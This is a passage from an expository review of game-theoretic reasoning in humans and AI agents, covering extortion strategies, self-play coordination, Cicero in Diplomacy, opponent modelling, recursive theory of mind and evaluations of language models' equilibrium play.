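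Dal Bó's subjects responded to these incentives. They cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time when $\delta$ was 0.75. Dal Bó also tested a version with 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, which lowers the threshold to about 0.45. At $\delta = 0.5$, cooperation is an equilibrium only in this second version, and both players cooperated in almost 19% of its rounds, compared with less than 3% in the first version.

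Knowing the opponent's strategy doesn't guarantee a good reply. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a computer that used the grim strategy, which cooperates until the player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The players were told exactly how it worked. With the payoffs in that experiment, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if $\delta$ was above 0.5 and always defect if it was below. Only 1–3% of people followed this policy throughout. Between 40% and 54%, depending on the group, cooperated at least once after they had defected, even though the computer was then certain to keep defecting. Others cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. The players knew the computer's strategy, so their mistakes were in working out the best response.

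### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a way to take advantage of an opponent who adapts. They use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so that mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1. An extortion strategy looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. One example uses these probabilities:

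- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after the extortioner cooperated and the opponent defected
- 7/26 after the extortioner defected and the opponent cooperated
- 0 after both defected

With these numbers, the extortioner's average gain above 1 point over a long game is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always defects averages 1 point a round. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages $(7/11) \times 3 \approx 1.91$ points and the extortioner averages $(7/11) \times 3 + (4/11) \times 5 \approx 3.73$. Always cooperating earns the opponent the most against this fixed strategy, and it is also what the extortioner wants.

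In the paper's abstract, Press and Dyson write that "only a player with a theory of mind about his opponent can do better". They mean something narrower than Premack and Woodruff did. Their player has a theory of mind if he thinks his opponent has a strategy of her own and could change it in response to what he does. Refusing to cooperate might then help him, because it hurts her too and may persuade her to accept a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But resistance achieves nothing against a fixed program, or against an extortioner who has set her strategy and "gone to lunch".

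In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program, without telling them what they were facing. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning that they never earned more than their opponent on average. The students cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones, although both kinds rewarded cooperation about equally. The extortionate programs beat the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

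Students may have refused because they wanted to punish unfairness, or 60 rounds may have been too few to learn that cooperation paid. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both the length of the game and whether people knew they were playing a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only when people knew this and had 500 rounds to learn, earning 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26 for generosity. When people played 500 rounds without knowing, generosity still did better. People's beliefs about the opponent therefore changed how they played against the same program.

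### Choosing the same equilibrium as a partner

Monica and Gary can't work out whether to meet at the film or at the football just by solving their game. The same problem arises even when everyone wants the same outcome. In a version of the stag hunt that Camerer and colleagues discuss, each player chooses a high or a low action. If everyone chooses high, each gets 1 point, but if anyone chooses low, those who chose high get nothing. A player who chooses low always gets a fixed amount, say 0.4 points.

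Everyone choosing high is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing low. The better choice depends on how likely the others are to choose high. If they choose at random, high has an expected payoff of 0.5 with one partner and 0.25 with two, so a player should choose high in a pair and low in a group of three. In experiments, too, larger groups end up at the worse equilibrium more often.

Artificial agents face this problem when developers train them by self-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that practises with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. But two agents trained separately will probably settle on different levers, and if each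 of the nine is equally likely, they match only one time in nine. They would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without having trained together.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with the same difficulty. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five coloured stacks, for a maximum of 25 points. Hints about colours or numbers are limited, so good teams give them extra meanings. For example, a hint about red might mean "play this card now". Other conventions could work just as well if both partners use the same one.

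Hu and colleagues tested a strong self-play program that averaged about 24 points when paired with a copy of itself, but only about 2.5 when paired with a separately trained version. They then trained agents that could not rely on arbitrary choices, such as giving one colour a special meaning. The best of these agents averaged about 16 points with human partners, compared with about 9 for the ordinary self-play program.

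Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with each other but much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model that imitated recorded human play worked better with human partners than the self-play agents did.

Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play is riskier in a cooperative game than in two-player poker. An opponent's unexpected moves can't hurt an equilibrium poker player, but in a cooperative game both players lose when one does something the other didn't expect. Better planning may not help, because the self-play agents had already found excellent plans for a partner who followed the same plans.

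### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines this problem with open conflict. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win outright. They negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An army usually can't dislodge another without support from a second one, so an attack often depends on whether a neighbour keeps a promise that the rules don't enforce.

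In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program by self-play on a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, it learned to play well among its own copies, much as a Hanabi team develops its own conventions, but its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

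Meta's Cicero, which the company presented in 2022, played the full game with negotiation. It combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planner that predicted the other players' orders and chose its own in response. The planner gave each possible order a value, but it also took into account how likely a human player would be to choose that order. A simple form of this method maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from human play. If people choose action $a$ with probability $h(a)$, and $u(a)$ is its value, the solution is

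$$\pi(a) \propto h(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people choose one order 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, although the second is worth 1 unit more. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the second order a probability of 40%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it gives 97%, close to the 100% of a player who cared only about value. With a very large $\lambda$, the probability returns to about 20%. The planner can therefore assign good moves a higher probability than imitation alone would, while keeping the probability low for moves that hardly any human would make.

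Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Pluribus also had several opponents and beat professionals at poker without a model of human play, so the number of players can't be the whole explanation. Poker players compete separately for the pot and are not allowed to help each other, whereas in Diplomacy it is hard to make progress without help. A program that can't predict what people expect of an ally will have trouble finding one.

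### How much to trust a forecast

An opponent model can be wrong, or the opponent can change strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can decide in advance how much to risk on the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced the restricted Nash response for this purpose. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $q$ and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when $q = 0$ and a best response to the model when $q = 1$.

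The modified rock-paper-scissors game shows what lies between. Suppose that the forecast is constant rock. The table compares four strategies, in points per round.

| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Against constant rock | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal blend of equilibrium and constant paper | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Restricted Nash response | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
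| Constant paper | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response here is the same for any $q$ between 1/4 and 3/4. It earns three quarters of the possible gain and risks only a quarter of a point. It does better than the simple blend in both columns because it never plays scissors, which does worst against rock, and plays enough rock to protect against an opponent who switches to scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equal or better worst case can earn more against the forecast. In two-player hold'em, their strategies still took advantage of predicted weaknesses and were much less exploitable than ordinary best responses.

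*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm) sets the stricter condition that a player's expected earnings over a whole match must never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. This rules out any gamble at the start. But some of the opponent's mistakes, which the paper calls gifts, give an equilibrium player more than the guaranteed amount. The player can keep a running total of this surplus and risk up to that total.

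In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, the equilibrium mix earns exactly 2 points against every action, so there are no gifts and the player can never safely depart from it. Suppose the opponent could also pass, which would give the player 3 points. After one pass, the player has a surplus of 1 point and can safely play paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent plays rock as predicted, the surplus grows to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, it falls to zero and the player returns to equilibrium.

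Poker does contain gifts, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker, where the jack can't win. Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their more aggressive safe methods earned significantly more in this game than choosing only among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who changed their play during the match, all the safe methods also did better than an ordinary best response, which doesn't limit how much a player can lose by mispredicting the opponent.

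## Must a player infer the opponent's mind, or only predict its moves?

A player calculates a restricted Nash response from a forecast of the opponent's play, and the calculation is the same however the player made the forecast. Counting past moves would be enough if it gave the right probabilities. This suggests that a player never strictly needs theory of mind, even in games where the best move depends on who the opponent is.

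### The argument from policies

An opponent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. The expected payoff of any plan the player considers depends on the opponent only through that policy. Suppose one opponent thinks about what the player believes, and another looks up each move in a table containing the same probabilities. The best response to both is the same, so a player who knows the policy gains nothing by finding out which opponent it is facing. This also applies to opponents who learn, because the history includes the player's own moves and the policy's probabilities can depend on them.

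The player still has to learn the opponent's policy, but that needn't involve mental states either. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind (predicting another agent) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting to it), and argue that neither requires an explicit model of a mind. A player could track a quantity that always varies with the opponent's beliefs, and predict just as well. It could also skip the prediction and learn from its rewards which of its own actions work best. Riemer and colleagues tested a simple table-based program that learns this second way in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the program came within 0.083 points a round of perfect play.

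But an opponent that never changes its move is the easiest case, and the argument leaves out how long the learning takes. If each player has two options, a round can go four ways, so a table with one row for each possible sequence of five rounds needs $4^5 = 1{,}024$ rows. In a 60-round match, the player would never see most of these sequences. An opponent who is learning about the player may also react to much earlier rounds.

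A player who assumes that the opponent is learning has far less to find out. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, built simulated players that make this assumption. When such a player faces an opponent of known sophistication, it has to estimate little more than the opponent's current beliefs, how quickly they change and how erratic the opponent's choices are. It can work out the rest by putting itself in the opponent's place. The assumption becomes a disadvantage when the opponent isn't learning.

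The program that won the first international rock-paper-scissors programming contest, in 2000, looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same to it. de Weerd and colleagues count this as theory of mind, because the program attributed to its opponent an intention to win. A defender of the argument from policies could reply that the program just had a better way of forecasting moves. Both descriptions fit, and under either one the program needed a forecast.

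### Three ways to play the same round

In hide and seek, also called matching pennies, Ben hides behind a tree or a wall and Ana picks one of the two places to search. She gets 1 point if she finds him, and he gets 1 point if she doesn't. In equilibrium both choose at random. Suppose the first five rounds went like this:

| Round | Ana searches | Ben hides | Ana's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tree | wall | 0 |
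| 2 | tree | wall | 0 |
| 3 | wall | wall | 1 |
| 4 | wall | wall | 1 |
| 5 | wall | wall | 1 |

In **fictitious play**, a rule from 1951, a player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as the probabilities of its next move and chooses the best response to them. Ben has chosen the wall five times out of five, so Ana searches there.

**Q-learning.** This method makes no forecast of Ben. It keeps a value $Q(a)$ for each of Ana's own actions and moves it towards the reward $r$ whenever she takes that action:

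$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and both values starting at 0.5, two failures reduce the tree's value to 0.125 and three successes raise the wall's to about 0.94, so Ana again searches the wall. Fuller versions keep separate values for different situations, such as what both players did last time, and also count the future rewards an action makes possible.

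**Recursive Bayesian play, or k-ToM.** In Devaine and colleagues' model, a 0-ToM player estimates how likely its opponent is to choose each option, allowing for that tendency to change over time. If it assumes no change, it behaves much like fictitious play. A 1-ToM player assumes its opponent is a 0-ToM player and uses Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) to infer how that opponent learns. A 2-ToM player assumes its opponent is at level 0 or 1 and has to learn which. In general, a k-ToM player assumes its opponent is at some lower level.

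For simplicity, suppose a 0-ToM Ben counts all Ana's searches equally, hides where she has searched less often, and chooses at random if the counts are equal. A 1-ToM Ana sees that he had reason to hide at the wall in rounds 2 to 4, because she had searched the tree more often. She has now searched the wall three times and the tree twice, so she expects Ben to move to the tree and searches there.

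A 2-ToM Ana would also consider that Ben might be at level 1. A level-1 Ben would have expected her to search wherever he had hidden most, so he would have left the wall after round 1. If each type makes its intended choice 80% of the time, and Ana initially thought both types equally likely, level 0 is 160 times as likely as level 1 after the five rounds. Either type would now hide behind the tree.

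If Ben is a 0-ToM player, the two simpler rules have just failed to predict his first change of place. But the same history also fits a stubborn Ben who likes the wall and ignores Ana. If the stubborn Ben picks the wall 80% of the time, the probability of five walls in a row is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. For the learning Ben it is $0.5 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.13$. If Ana started out thinking the two were equally likely, she should now give the stubborn Ben a probability of 72% and search the wall. If Ben then hides behind the tree, the learning Ben becomes more likely, at 61%. The 1-ToM player treats Ben as a learner a round earlier only because it never considered the stubborn Ben.

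### Do deeper levels pay?

de Weerd and colleagues ran their simulated players against opponents exactly one order lower. Each player has a learning speed between 0 and 1. At 0 it never changes its beliefs, and at 1 it expects the opponent to repeat its last move. Each player also keeps a level of confidence in each order of reasoning, which rises when that order predicts a move correctly and no lower order did.

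In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 20 games per match, first-order players beat zero-order ones on average whenever their own learning speed was above 0.1. They won almost every game when both sides learned fast, because a fast zero-order learner confidently expects its opponent to repeat the previous move, which makes it easy to predict. Second-order players had nearly as large an advantage over first-order ones. Third-order players did only slightly better than second-order ones. Fourth-order players had no advantage over third-order ones, and the faster learner won.

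Three actions allow only three different predictions, which might have limited the benefit of higher-order theory of mind. de Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other, and the gains still levelled off. Theory of mind helped less in another five-action version, where every action loses to two others, so even a player who knows what the opponent believes can't be sure how it will reply.

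They also tested Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins the round. On a scale from −1 to 1, third-order players had an average score above 0.1 only against second-order opponents that never learned.

Their explanation is that a second-order opponent can't model a third-order player who is reasoning at the second order. All its predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and gradually returns to zero-order play. When the third-order player adjusts, the opponent can predict it again and goes back to second-order play. This constant switching makes the opponent hard to predict.

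In further simulations of rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than representing its mental states. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind helped in ways that memory could not. This fits the argument about tables, because the best move in Limited Bidding depends on which tokens are left, and a player meets each combination less often.

Devaine and colleagues ran all 25 pairings of players from level 0 to level 4, 500 times each, and compared their earnings after 512 rounds. In hide and seek, the higher-level player always won, and the lower-level player tended to predict its opponent's moves wrongly. Level-0 players were wrong about almost every move of a level-1 opponent. But the winner's gains shrank as the gap in levels widened, because a high-level player has more possibilities to consider and finds it harder to identify a simple opponent.

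They also used a coordination game like Monica and Gary's choice between a film and football. Two level-0 players failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 players. Pairs with different levels did well, and levels above 2 brought no further benefit. Two level-2 players succeeded because one mistakenly came to believe that its partner was at level 0 and the other that its partner was at level 1, so they behaved like a pair with different levels.

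To see which levels would survive, Devaine and colleagues simulated populations in which the types that earned more became more common. When all the games were competitive, level 4 took over. With enough cooperative games and enough rounds to learn in, the population settled into a mix of levels 1 and 2. Level 0 died out unless games lasted a single round. The results changed little when the simulations also included players who always used equilibrium strategies and players who learned only from rewards. The equilibrium players never survived, and the reward learners survived only when games were short.

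So in competitive play, level 4 beats level 3 in one study but not in the other. The length of play may be part of the reason, because 512 rounds give a player much more time to identify an opponent than 20 do. The players also differ, since Devaine and colleagues' players infer how fast the opponent learns, while de Weerd and colleagues' players assume that it learns at their own speed.

Limited depth also does well in other simulations. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found diminishing returns from theory of mind beyond the second order when players trade with each other. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found that limited reasoning can spread by natural selection in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. One condition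 was that players sometimes make reasoning mistakes.

### When can two learners predict each other?

Economists have studied a more general question, which is whether players who learn about each other end up in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which they do. For two players, the theorem assumes that:

- they play the same game forever, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones
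- each knows their own payoffs
- each best-responds to their beliefs about the other's strategy, and revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule
- each gave the other's actual strategy some positive probability at the start, however small.

The last condition is called a grain of truth. If all four conditions hold, the players eventually predict each other's future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or attribute mental states to each other, so the theorem supports the argument from policies.

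A short calculation shows why a grain is enough. Suppose Ana gave Ben's true strategy a probability of $\varepsilon$. Let $P(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$, and $\hat{P}(h)$ the probability that Ana's beliefs gave it in advance. Then $\hat{P}(h)$ is at least $\varepsilon P(h)$, and so

$$\ln \frac{P(h)}{\hat{P}(h)} \leq \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The left-hand side sums one term per round. Each term is, on average, positive if her forecast for that round is wrong and zero if it is exactly right. Her total expected error is therefore limited, however long they play. For $\varepsilon = 1/1000$ the limit is about 6.9, so large errors must eventually become rare.

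Ana learns only what Ben does in situations that come up. Suppose they play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and she thinks he uses either tit-for-tat or the grim strategy. If both always cooperate, she will predict him perfectly and never find out which one he uses.

The grain of truth is a more demanding condition in an infinite game than in a finite one. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, discuss a related condition, absolute continuity, which requires players to assign positive probability to anything that has a real chance of happening. They call it innocuous in a finite game but strong in an infinite one, where it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time. Accurate prediction is possible without absolute continuity. For example, someone who thinks that every bias of a coin is equally likely assigns zero probability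 to the exact bias, but still learns to predict the coin's long-run behaviour.

A greater difficulty is that the opponent is also best-responding to its own beliefs. Nachbar proved in 1997 that learning and optimizing can then conflict. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) summarizes the result: players can't always both keep a grain of truth and best-respond after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The strategies a player can learn to predict often exclude the opponent's optimal ones. Nachbar assumes that both players can learn similar kinds of strategies, and a wide enough range to include simple variations on each.

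Suppose Ana repeatedly seeks Ben in a game of hide and seek, and each can learn to predict any strategy in some large set of strategies that don't randomize. If both use strategies from this set and best-respond to their predictions, Ana will learn to find Ben every time and Ben will learn to escape every time. These can't both happen, so at least one of them must be using a strategy that the other can't learn or failing to best-respond.

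Foster and Young showed in 2001 that small changes in payoffs can disrupt randomized play. They considered games like matching pennies in which a small random amount, drawn once before play begins, shifts each payoff, and each player is uncertain about the other's payoffs. They proved that perfectly rational players then fail to learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use, and that their play doesn't settle into equilibrium. A rational player randomizes only when two actions look exactly equally good, which almost never happens after the shift. The player therefore nearly always has a definite preference, which the opponent would exploit if they could predict it. Acting on a prediction also gives the opponent something new to observe, which may change what they do next.

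Norman (2022) found a middle way, Kang explains, by asking players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after histories that never occur. Players can then both learn and optimize, except in a class called MM* games. In an MM* game, the most each player can secure by committing to a single action, given that the opponent best-responds, is less than the lowest payoff that the opponent's mixed strategies can hold that player to.

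| Game | Committing to one action | Lowest payoff the opponent can impose | MM*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek | 0 | 1/2 | yes |
| Modified rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | no |
| Film or football (Monica) | 2 | 2/3 | no |

The difficult games are therefore those in which being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage. Kang's convergence proof for language-model agents builds on Norman's result and keeps its exclusion of games like rock-paper-scissors.

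Theory of mind doesn't remove these limits. A k-ToM player assumes its opponent is at a lower level, so when two players of the same level meet, each assigns zero probability to the other's true level. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations of hide and seek, such pairs predicted each other no better than chance. From level 2 upwards, each player was almost always convinced that the other was exactly one level below it.

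### Telling a belief-based player from a reactive one

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Play* that a player can earn a high payoff in hide and seek by exploiting action frequencies or patterns in its rewards, so its payoff alone doesn't reveal how it made its choices. They therefore use simulated opponents whose beliefs and action probabilities they know exactly. This lets them measure how accurately a player predicts the opponent's next move, separately from its payoff, and check its reports of the opponent's beliefs against the actual beliefs. They can also give the player the correct belief and see whether its choices improve. If its choices improve, the player can use that information but had not worked it out from the history of play.

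When players can't report their reasoning, one clue to whether they infer the opponent's mind is how they respond to their own past moves. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, measured this response in simulated seekers. Level-0 players tended to copy the opponent's recent choices. Level-1 players tended to switch away from their own recent choices because they expected the opponent to have learned from them.

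The same study had 26 people play 60-round sessions against four programs: 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM players, and a random one that favoured one option 65% of the time. The instructions described the task as hide and seek against other players in one condition, and as a choice between two slot machines in the other. The options, feedback and programs were equivalent in both. On average, participants finished 1.79 points ahead per session in hide and seek and 1.28 points behind on the slot machines. The description made no clear difference against the random program, where modelling beliefs can't help.

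They also tended to repeat their choices and copy the last winning option on the slot machines, but tended to switch in hide and seek. Devaine and colleagues fitted 13 models of learning to these choices. Models with recursive beliefs fitted best in hide and seek, and models without them fitted best on the slot machines.

This is good evidence that people use different methods in the two settings, but it isn't conclusive. The slot machines always came second, so participants may have been tired, although fatigue should also have hurt them against the random program. A more basic problem is that a weighted sum of both players' recent moves predicts between 72% and 86% of a simulated k-ToM player's choices. Devaine and colleagues accept that someone could learn such a rule without thinking about beliefs, but their participants showed hardly any sign of doing so within 60 rounds.

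A sharper test would change what the opponent knows without changing the record of play. Suppose Ana finds out after round 5 that Ben couldn't see where she searched in rounds 3 to 5. He knows only that she tried the tree twice, so he should still expect her there and stay behind the wall. If Ana reasons about Ben's beliefs, she now searches the wall instead of the tree. Fictitious play and Q-learning make the same choice as before, because the moves and points haven't changed. That choice also happens to be the wall, so the evidence that Ana uses beliefs is her switch rather than her score. A player using a large enough table that recorded what Ben had seen would eventually make the same switch, so the test is most informative the first time Ana faces it.

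## How well do reasoning models find equilibria?

A player doesn't need to forecast the opponent if they have a dominant action, or if they want only the guaranteed payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. Zheng and colleagues reported that reasoning models do well in games with a clear solution like this. Their claim covers several separate abilities. A model may identify an action that is always best but be unable to calculate the probabilities of a mixed strategy. It may also calculate them correctly and then fail to choose at random.

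### Seeing a dominant action

In the harmony game, each player has an action that is best for them whatever the other player does, and that action is also best for the other player. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented the game to language models as a choice between a green and a blue investment. The table shows one player's points.

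| Player's choice | Other chooses green | Other chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 8 | 7 |
| Blue | 7 | 3 |

The models played repeated rounds against a scripted opponent. They learned its reputation beforehand and saw a picture of its facial expression after each round. None of this should matter, because green always earns more. But three older models that don't reason before answering (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o) chose green only about 60% of the time. Their explanations suggest they often copied the opponent. In one game, after both players had chosen blue, GPT-4o called blue the safer choice, although against blue it earns 3 points and green earns 7.

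Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, each played 18 games and chose green in every round. A model that always cooperated would get the same perfect score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, these models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and only 18% with extortionate ones, so their choices evidently depended on the payoffs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because the newer models also differ in size and training. When de Melo and colleagues set the reasoning effort to its minimum, the three models still chose green all but once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to blue in the fifth round of one game to try to influence an opponent who had chosen blue four times in a row. So the models hardly needed long reasoning to find the dominant action. Reasoning is also not enough by itself, because none of six smaller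 open-weight models chose green every time, even though some of them were reasoning models.

Defecting is dominant in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma if both players know it is the last. Against generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash always cooperated in some conditions and never in others, depending on the opponent's reputation and expression. Claude's choice is a mistake only if its sole objective is to maximize its own points. Its play in the harmony game can't show whether that is its objective, because cooperating is the dominant action there.

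### Agreement between models

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' other scores varied much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

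Affonso concludes that competitive rationality is a shared property of these models, writing that they come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies and to truthful bidding in auctions where that is the dominant strategy. But the small spread in scores shows only that the 25 models score alike, and they could all be making the same mistake. The coordination score is also a poor test of equilibrium play because it measures how often two players choose the same option. Two equilibrium players match half the time in matching pennies, but so do a player who always picks heads and an opponent who strictly alternates, even though both are completely predictable.

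At least one of the benchmarks also looks wrong. In the 11–20 game, as Affonso describes it, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. The player who requests less receives that amount and the other gets nothing. If they tie, they split the money. The stated equilibrium is for both to request 15, which would earn each player $7.50, but either could earn $14 by requesting 14 instead.

The study offers a fairly clean test of what reasoning adds, because it includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without their thinking modes. Thinking raised the strategic depth score for both. The score was also higher for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 than for V3, its counterpart without reasoning. In games like Nagel's, guesses closer to equilibrium get a higher score, but they don't necessarily earn more. The strongest models played each game only once against each scripted opponent,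 so their individual scores are imprecise.

### A measure of rationality that failed

Economists sometimes treat rationality as a matter of degree. In the logit model of choice, a player takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$. A player with $\lambda = 0$ chooses at random, and a player with a very large $\lambda$ almost always chooses the best action. (A larger $\lambda$ had the opposite effect in Cicero's formula.) In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, rock is the best response to uniform play. Against a uniform player, someone with $\lambda = 1$ would choose rock 45% of the time, and someone with $\lambda = 10$ would choose it 96% of the time. When every player chooses this way and correctly expects the others to do so, the result is a quantal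 response equilibrium.

In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun proposed $\lambda$ as a measure of strategic sophistication in language models, but they withdrew much of the paper after checking their transcripts. The corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), traces the main problem to a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Reasoning models often used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software filled in a fixed move without warning.

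In one bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least that high, which the opponent can challenge. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, returned an empty answer 1,274 times out of 1,280, and GPT-5-mini did so 1,101 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's moves, so the model appeared to be shrewdly exploiting cooperative opponents. In an auction, the software replaced an empty answer with the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer appeared to play perfectly.

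Pechon-Elkins and Chun could still estimate $\lambda$ for five models in the bluffing game, with values from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. They no longer interpret these values as rationality, because doubling all the payoffs would halve $\lambda$ and the estimates still rely on a payoff formula that doesn't match the game the models played. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried.

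The wording of the rules also mattered. In equilibrium, a player with a secret number of 3 or less bluffs two thirds of the time. With such numbers, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original instructions, but between 65% and 67% under two rewordings of the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three versions. GPT-4o-mini's rates under the rewordings happen to be close to the equilibrium rate, but a model can reach the right overall rate while bluffing with the wrong numbers. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning models play rationally, though it does show that the testing software can produce a low or high score.

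### Computation or recall?

The harmony game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies appear in many textbooks, so a model might have memorized the answers without being able to work them out. Nie and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It gave the right answers for well-known games presented by name. On unnamed zero-sum games with random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9, it solved 34% of the 2×2 games, 18% of the 3×3 games and 2% of the 5×5 games. Showing it three solved examples first reduced its success on 2×2 games to 10%.

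These percentages depend on how the test defines success. The model must give a mixed strategy for each player, and the pair counts as a success if its exploitability is below 0.10. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, uniform random play by both players has an exploitability of 1/12, or 0.083, on the same scale, so it would pass. The model also gets four attempts at each game, and the program keeps the one with the lowest exploitability, so the percentages are higher than a user would see by asking once.

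Nie and colleagues also trained the model in two ways, using only 2×2 and 3×3 games. One method showed it correct solutions computed by linear programming. The other gave it only a reward that rose as exploitability fell, much like the automatic checks used to train reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
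| Each side takes the action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on solutions, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on solutions, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on rewards, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The original model did much worse than a simple rule that never randomizes. After training on solutions, it solved 61% of 5×5 games, a size not included in its training. Counting only first answers, the trained model solved 33% and the original model solved none. Reordering the rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs hardly changed the trained model's performance, which suggests that it had learned something like a method. Training on rewards was less reliable. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point solved 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 games.

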